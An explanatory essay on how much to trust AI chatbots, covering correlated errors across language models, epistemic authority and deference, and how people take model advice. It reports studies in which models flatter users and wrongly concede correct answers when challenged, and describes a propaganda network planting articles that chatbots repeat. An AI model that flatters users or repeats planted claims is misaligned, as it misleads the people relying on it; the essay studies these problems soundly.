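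Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how strongly errors correlate across copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Ten copies traded in a market on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single copy working alone (70.2 percent), and its accuracy stayed flat as it grew from 5 copies to 40.

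Mixing models helped somewhat. The correlation between models from four developers was about 0.40, so ten such models would be worth about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of the same model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear effect on accuracy. That fits an argument in *Value of independence between experts* that groups are less likely to accept errors when their members criticize a claim from a wider range of viewpoints, though a copy playing a sceptic still has only the same information as the other copies.

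Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers. This step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of models, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger version. Their explanation is plausible, because such training pushes a model towards one favoured way of answering. However, all the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, and models that learned from the same public are especially likely to get the same ones wrong.

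Larger surveys also found shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had publicly stated any direct connection between the two models.

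The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they fail together, which can matter more. Suppose two models are each right 80 percent of the time and, when both are wrong, give the same answer 60 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 4 percent of questions, and an answer they agree on is right about 96 percent of the time. If they always fail on the same questions, that drops to about 87 percent.

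In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula, three forecasters whose errors have the average correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro concludes that the three models are "a single oracle with noise". He contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research.

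Spiro's measure probably overstates how alike the models are, because it counts a forecast's error as the difference between the stated probability and what happened. If an event really had a 10 percent chance and it happens, every well-informed forecaster is too low by 90 points, and their errors match because the event was unlikely. It would be fairer to compare the models with individual human forecasters on the same questions, calculating their errors in the same way.

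### How much correlation is too much?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a more general objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the survey of 71 models.) To say that models agree too much, a researcher needs a baseline for how much independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues assumed that all wrong answers to a question are equally likely to be chosen. Jo and colleagues reanalysed nearly the same data with a baseline that allows some questions and answer choices to be harder than others. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

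The result also depends on which models are in the sample. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found hardly any excess correlation, because each shared mistake made the question look hard. As they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, the excess correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also prove that for any pattern of agreement, some sufficiently flexible baseline will make the models look independent.

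This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say whether AI models in general have become a monoculture. It matters less to Karl, who wants to know how much weight to give their agreement on his question. Suppose two models are right 95 percent of the time on easy yes-or-no questions and 65 percent of the time on hard ones, and that their errors are independent within each group. If half of all questions are easy, an answer they agree on is right 91 percent of the time. If both models were instead right 80 percent of the time on every question, with independent errors, that figure would be 94 percent. In the first case, an answer they agree on is right more than 99 percent of the time if the question is easy, but only 78 percent if it is hard. So shared difficulty makes agreement weaker evidence for someone who can't tell whether his question is easy or hard, even if neither model has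 influenced the other and they were trained on different text.

### One voice that looks like many

Goldman's other example is a rumour that several people have accepted uncritically from the same source. Online, someone can produce this situation on purpose.

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. It published millions of articles in 2024, but its sites have few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported testing ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, and several cited the network's articles as sources.

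Later audits found lower rates with different questions. In 2025 Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that four chatbots repeated false claims in 5 percent of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8 percent. They argued that this happens mainly on subjects that reliable outlets have covered little, so a search finds hardly anything else. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation, found the same year that about 18 percent of chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources linked to the Russian state. The rates aren't directly comparable, because NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote and worded some of its questions to invite them. Also, a chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it.

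Whatever the true rate, the network benefits when readers count copies of an article as separate sources. Suppose a reader gives a report from an obscure news site a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Five independent reports of a claim should raise her confidence in it from 50 to 88 percent, but five copies of one report should raise it only to 60 percent. She can easily mistake copies for independent reports when a chatbot lists five links with different names. If a second chatbot finds the same five sites, she may think she has ten sources.

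An error can appear to have independent support without anyone planning it. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names no real technique, seems to have arisen when scanning software joined words from neighbouring columns of a 1950s paper. It later appeared in about twenty published papers, in some perhaps because of a translation error. In 2025 Aaron Snoswell and colleagues reported in *The Conversation* that when they gave models passages from the original papers to continue, several supplied the phrase. A scientist who saw it in several papers and then asked a chatbot about it could easily think that many people had vouched for the technique.

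Text written by models can enter new training data in the same way. If a chatbot makes up a rule about rice and people post it on recipe sites, a later model may learn the rule from those sites. The sites and both models would then agree because of a single invention. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before, and found that rare content disappeared first. Other researchers have found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this loss. But even a model that loses no quality can learn an earlier model's inventions, which makes its agreement with that model weaker evidence.

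People may pass on a chatbot's claims too. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models would have produced, but this could be because they were also moving towards the true outcomes. The study would probably have missed a small effect, and forecasters on such a site are unusually careful. If Ines now looks up food questions on the chatbot that Karl uses, her agreement with it is no longer independent evidence.

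Claims can become more credible as they spread if people drop the implausible ones, and Coady thinks this often happens with rumours. Alexandra replies that this is true in some settings, such as workplaces, where people have a stake in the truth and somebody usually knows it. Groups that share a false belief instead pass on whatever fits it, as medieval Europeans did with murder accusations against Jews. Judging claims by plausibility would not protect a model from the planted articles if they fitted the rest of what it had read.

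The right discount is also hard to calculate. Pilditch and colleagues show that standard probability methods work well for a few sources with known connections, but fail when the sources communicate with one another, as people and models increasingly do.

### Signs of independence

The clearest sign that an answer adds independent evidence is that it draws on different inputs, such as a photograph of Karl's own rice. Two chatbots that search separate databases also provide better evidence than two that find the same page. Karl can check whether their answers are independent by following the links back to where each claim began and counting the origins instead of the links.

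A separate check also helps if it can reveal that the original answer is wrong, as running a program or checking a proof by computer can. Asking a model to review its own answer often doesn't do this. When Begin and colleagues had their small model revise its answers three times, its accuracy fell from 76 to 67 percent. A different model is a better checker, but it may make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking other models' answers accepts wrong answers it would have given itself, and so overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

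Asking the same model again has some value, but of a different kind. Pilditch and colleagues explain that getting the same reading repeatedly from one device can show that it isn't producing noise. If the device's reliability is in doubt, this can sometimes confirm a claim more than a reading from a second device would. Similarly, a chatbot that gives the same answer ten times offers limited reassurance that the answer isn't random.

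The most informative sign of independence is that a model disagrees with its sources more often where they are wrong than where they are right. A model that answered at random would disagree equally often in both cases. If the chatbot in the worked example copies the leaflet half the time, it contradicts 40 percent of the leaflet's false statements and 10 percent of its true ones. Physicists saw something like this when several of GPT-6 Astra's answers contradicted experts' unpublished solutions and turned out to be right.

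In Karl's case, many recipes call for washing raw chicken, but food agencies advise against it because washing spreads bacteria. A chatbot that also advises against it has shown some independence from recipe writers, but it may be following the agencies. To test whether it is also independent of the agencies, researchers would need cases in which the agencies were wrong. Once an agency corrects its advice, new models can learn the correction from their training data, so researchers could use an older model whose training ended before the change and check whether its answers already cast doubt on the old advice.

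## How far should a person defer to a model?

Suppose tests show that a chatbot is far more accurate about food safety than Karl is. He thinks a box of rice is safe to eat, but the chatbot's answer is that it isn't. He could replace his view with that answer, or he could weigh the answer against his other reasons. When the source is a person, philosophers treat this as a question about epistemic authority, where an authority is a source much better placed than oneself to get the truth in some domain. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) explains that a small advantage is not enough. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time. An authority need not be an expert, either. A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without knowing much about fish.

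### Can a model be an authority?

On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more about its field than the person who defers to it. If models have no beliefs, they know nothing, so they can't be authorities. But people deal with chatbots in many of the ways they deal with experts, so Rico Hauswald revised the standard view in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). His proposal, quoted in Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), is that deferring to a model means taking its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. The outputs must be reliably related to the truth, but the model doesn't have to believe anything.

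Bell objects that this definition includes too much. A tree's rings are a reliable sign of its age, so the definition would make the tree an authority on its own age. One of Jäger's definitions suggests a repair, because it also requires an authority to be able and prepared to help the other person. A tree doesn't meet that requirement, but a chatbot does, at least in the sense that its developers built it to answer people's questions.

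Mizrahi gives two arguments against calling models authorities. First, they are "bullshit machines", which produce text without regard for whether it is true, so their outputs don't deserve epistemic respect. Second, they can't take responsibility for their outputs. Neither argument settles what Karl should believe. His cellar thermometer has the same two failings, and its record still justifies relying on it. Mizrahi may still be right that models don't deserve respect, since Karl can rely on a source without respecting it.

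A different objection, from Ferrario, Facchini and Termine's *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), is that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, so people have no general duty to rely on a system just because its predictions are accurate. According to *New Publication*, a summary of the paper from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, language models can have at most weak authority in certain contexts.

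Understanding does matter in unusual cases. Ines knows why old rice is dangerous, so she can see that a week in the freezer is different from a week in the refrigerator. A source with an excellent record on ordinary cases might miss this, though researchers could check by testing it on unusual ones. Ferrario and his co-authors think that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. That seems a fair description of a doctor who uses a diagnostic system well, but she still has to decide when to overrule it.

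### Pre-emption and the track record

Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate political authority's orders replace a citizen's own reasons for acting. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea to belief in 2012. On her view, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason for a person to believe it too. This reason replaces the person's other reasons and "is not simply added to them", which philosophers call pre-emption. The person can still think about the old reasons, but no longer bases the belief on them.

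The main argument for pre-emption appeals to the authority's track record. Suppose the chatbot is right about 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and Karl about 70 percent, and that their errors are independent. Their answers then fall into four groups:

| | Karl right | Karl wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot right** | 63% | 27% |
| **Chatbot wrong** | 7% | 3% |

Karl and the chatbot disagree on 34 percent of questions, and the chatbot is right in 79 percent of those disagreements. If Karl always adopts its answer, he will be right 90 percent of the time. If he keeps his own answer in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random, he will be right only 85 percent of the time. Raz concluded that people can match an authority's performance only by letting its judgement replace their own.

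This shows which answer Karl should accept, but not how confident he should be. When he and the chatbot agree, they are right in 63 out of 66 cases, or 95 percent. When they disagree, he should be only 79 percent sure of the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot's answer replaced his own reasons, he would be 90 percent sure in both cases. Katherine Dormandy similarly argues that an authority's opinion and a good reason of one's own can together support a belief better than the opinion does alone. This difference in confidence can affect what Karl does, since he might act on a 95 percent chance but look for more evidence at 79 percent. It would disappear if his own opinion had come from the chatbot.

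The argument also relies on averages. Suppose Karl can answer a fifth of the questions by looking, such as whether the lid is cracked, and is right on those 95 percent of the time. If he can tell which questions these are, he should trust himself on them and the chatbot on the rest. He will then be right 91 percent of the time, slightly more often than the chatbot.

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann reply that in such cases the question no longer belongs to the expert's domain, because the layperson's method of answering it is at least as good. For example, an astronomer might predict that a comet will be visible tonight, and a layperson might look up at a clear sky and not see it. Jäger objects that the layperson's method would be just as good if she did see the comet, so the astronomer would lose her authority by being proved right. It seems simpler to say that the astronomer remains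 an authority but the layperson has new evidence.

### More information or better judgement

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two kinds of expert in *Two Mistakes about Credence and Chance* (2004). A database expert simply has more information. An analyst expert is better at judging what a given body of evidence shows. A person defers to them in different ways. Let *H* be a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. To treat someone as a database expert about *H* is to have probabilities that satisfy

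*P*(*H* | the expert's probability for *H* is *x*) = *x*.

If the weather forecaster gives rain a probability of 60 percent, so should her listener. To treat someone as an analyst expert, a person adds his own evidence *E* and asks what probability the expert would give to *H* in the light of it:

*P*(*H* | *E*, and the expert's probability for *H* given *E* is *x*) = *x*.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives an example in which the difference matters. His forecaster thinks there is only a 5 percent chance of rain, but she doesn't know that he has secretly been seeding the clouds. He shouldn't adopt her figure, even if he thinks her judgement is perfect. He should adopt the figure she would give if she knew about the seeding. (Elga calls an advisor whom one treats in this way a "guru", which is nearly the opposite of what Goldman meant by the word.)

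Suppose Karl describes some symptoms to a chatbot, and it gives him a 10 percent chance of having a certain disease. He also has a positive test result that he didn't mention. Such a result is nine times as likely in people who have the disease as in people who don't. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Karl multiplies these by 9 to get even odds, so the right figure is 50 percent.

The chatbot may not have made a mistake. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, links deference to calibration. A source is calibrated in this sense if the claims it gives a 10 percent chance turn out to be true 10 percent of the time. Suppose 1,000 people have symptoms like Karl's and 100 of them have the disease, as a well-calibrated chatbot would predict. If the test is positive for 90 percent of those who have the disease and 10 percent of those who don't, 90 people with the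 disease and 90 without it will test positive, so half of those who test positive have it. The 10 percent figure is correct for all 1,000 people but too low for those who, like Karl, tested positive.

This situation is common with chatbots. The chatbot has learned from far more medical writing than Karl could read, but Karl knows things about himself that nobody has written down. It may therefore be a database expert for him about the disease in general but not about his own case. Karl can tell it the test result, and if it is a good analyst, its answer will rise to about 50 percent. He must not then count the result again himself, because multiplying the odds by 9 a second time would give 90 percent. He could make the same mistake if he uploaded his medical records and forgot that they included the test.

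Jäger retells a story by Józef Bocheński about his time as a trainee pilot. After careful calculations, Bocheński decided to fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the journey by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and left without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed, but he couldn't tell whether the instructor had found his calculations wrong or had never considered them. A chatbot's user can at least paste in the calculations and ask whether they are wrong.

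Karl can also check whether the chatbot is a good analyst. He can ask the same question in separate conversations, with and without the test result, and see whether the figure changes by about the right amount. The figure should not change if he only adds that he is very worried.

Few advisors deserve complete deference of either kind. Elga would believe his forecaster if she predicted snow, but not if she predicted that it would rain eggplants. Deferring also gives no guidance when two advisors disagree, as Roussos points out. If one chatbot says 10 percent and another says 30, Karl can't adopt both figures.

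Another difficulty is that good advisors are often unsure how far people should trust them. According to *Deference done better*, the most popular rules for deferring become inconsistent when applied to such "modest" experts. It proposes instead that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision using that person's opinions rather than one's own. *Local Trust* emphasizes that real expertise is nearly always limited in scope, so Karl might let the chatbot's probabilities decide whether he eats the rice, but not whether he moves to another city.

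### Lange's total evidence view

On a total evidence view, an authority's opinion is one reason among others, though often a very strong one. Lange (2025) defends such a view in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, partly because he thinks three standard objections to pre-emption are even stronger when the authority is an AI system:

- Authorities can overlook things. A system with an excellent record may seem infallible, and its users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know.
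- People in irrational communities learn to trust bad authorities, as Jennifer Lackey argued. An AI system can also influence what its users read, and it may show none of the hesitation or incoherence that would give away a bad human expert.
- Pre-emption tells people to stop relying on their own reasons, even good ones. A doctor who defers to a human colleague can usually reconstruct some of the colleague's reasons, but an opaque system may give her nothing to replace her own.

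The third objection applies better to a scanner that prints only a diagnosis than to a chatbot, which will explain its answer if asked. But explanations can encourage too much deference. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that people tend to defer to a chatbot that displays its reasoning because they see it as humanlike and intellectually superior. The paper also argues that people can legitimately treat a technology as an authority only if they understand well enough what it does. A written explanation gives them little of that understanding if the model would have reached the same answer without writing the explanation.

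Lange proposes that people defer to an AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

1. **Domain mismatch.** The question is outside the field in which testing has shown the system to be reliable.
2. **Signs of unreliability.** There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
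4. **Novel evidence.** The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

He thinks this would help experts keep their skills, because they would have to watch for the exceptions. It also gives a reason for human oversight unrelated to who is to blame when things go wrong. He thinks few current systems meet his standards, though some narrow tools for reading medical images come close.

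The rule is easy to apply, but it is more a test for when to defer than a way of weighing reasons. When none of the four conditions holds, the user simply defers, much as she would under pre-emption. When one does hold, the rule doesn't determine what she should believe. Karl's positive test result is clearly novel evidence, for example, but he needs the calculation with odds to get from 10 percent to 50. Still, nobody can do such a calculation for every answer, so the four conditions are a useful guide to when it is worth doing.

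Some settings call for caution even when the rule favours deference. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, argues that only weak deference is appropriate in court, or wherever people must be able to publicly justify relying on an expert.

Pre-emption also suits people who want an answer better than people who want to understand it. Jäger observes that good teachers usually want students to see which of their own reasons are mistaken and why, rather than to abandon those reasons. He adds that Socrates could improve people's understanding of a subject without knowing the answers himself. A chatbot might do the same for Karl. If he asks it to find the weak point in his argument that the rice is safe, he can judge the criticism himself instead of taking the chatbot's word for it.

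### Default trust and flattery

Non-reductionists think it is reasonable to believe a stranger by default, and some philosophers want to extend this trust to machines. Mizrahi quotes a view that He and Yang modelled on Thomas Reid's. On this view, if a machine "robustly performs" two artificial tendencies, one towards truthfulness and the other towards caution, a person is justified in believing its statements unless there is some reason for doubt.

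The tendencies are well chosen, but Karl can't directly observe them in the machine. On this view, he could be justified in believing one chatbot and not another even if they seemed exactly alike to him. The view describes what a trustworthy model would be like, but he can't use it to determine whether he is talking to one.

Arnon Keren defends pre-emption by appealing to trust. When Ines tells Karl something, she invites him to trust her, and Keren thinks that trusting her means giving up precautions against error, including the use of his own reasons. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, so Karl can trust Ines and still keep some of those precautions.

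Chatbots' tendency to flatter users is a good reason to stay on guard. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that an early model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted mistakes on 98 percent of questions when a user questioned its answers. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 newer models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants also rated flattering responses as better and trusted the flattering models more. People who choose a chatbot by how sensible it seems may therefore end up with one that shares their mistakes, much like the people in Lackey's irrational communities.

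Flattery makes a chatbot's agreement weaker evidence. Take the chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time when Karl is right 70 percent of the time, and suppose that when he gives his opinion first, it automatically agrees half the time and otherwise answers independently. It will then agree with 95 percent of his correct opinions and 55 percent of his wrong ones, so its agreement should raise his confidence from 70 percent to only 80 percent. If he had kept his opinion to himself, a matching answer would have justified 95 percent confidence. He should therefore ask before saying what he thinks, though he should still mention relevant facts such as the test result.

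If a model had passed tests for flattery and sensitivity to phrasing in some field, its users could rely on its answers in that field without checking each one. Their trust would rest on the tests, unlike the trust people give strangers by default.

### How people take a model's advice

Experiments on advice often measure how far people move from their first estimate towards someone else's. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them another estimate and let them revise their own. Everyone saw the same estimate, but people who were told it came from an algorithm moved about 45 percent of the way towards it, compared with about 30 percent for those told it came from other people. In another experiment, national security professionals gave less weight to the algorithm's advice than laypeople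 did, which made their answers less accurate.

Medical advice produced the opposite pattern. In *Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice* (2024), Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people answers to patients' questions. When participants thought AI had helped to write an answer, they rated it as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it. However, they were judging imaginary cases and had no first opinion to revise.

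Whether a speaker is labelled an AI or a human seems to matter less when people hear arguments. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo talk with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Confidence in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran similar conversations with 955 people and told some of them that they were talking to a human expert, which made no significant difference. These people were probably responding to the facts and arguments, so the result is not evidence that they would have taken a model's bare word as readily as an expert's.

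Doctors sometimes defer too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The track-record argument is strongest here, because the written case contained everything relevant and the doctors had no patient to question.

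Radiologists often have information that an image-reading system has not used, such as a patient's history. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that seeing the patient's history improved radiologists' diagnoses, but seeing the system's predictions did not consistently improve them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own information. They also counted some evidence twice, because they treated the predictions and their own information as independent when both were partly based on the same image.

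People also judge a chatbot's answers by features that have little to do with accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when they didn't make it more accurate. Admitting uncertainty can help. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Such phrases are useful only if the system produces them mainly when it is likely to be wrong, because people can't tell which answers to doubt if it hedges them all equally.
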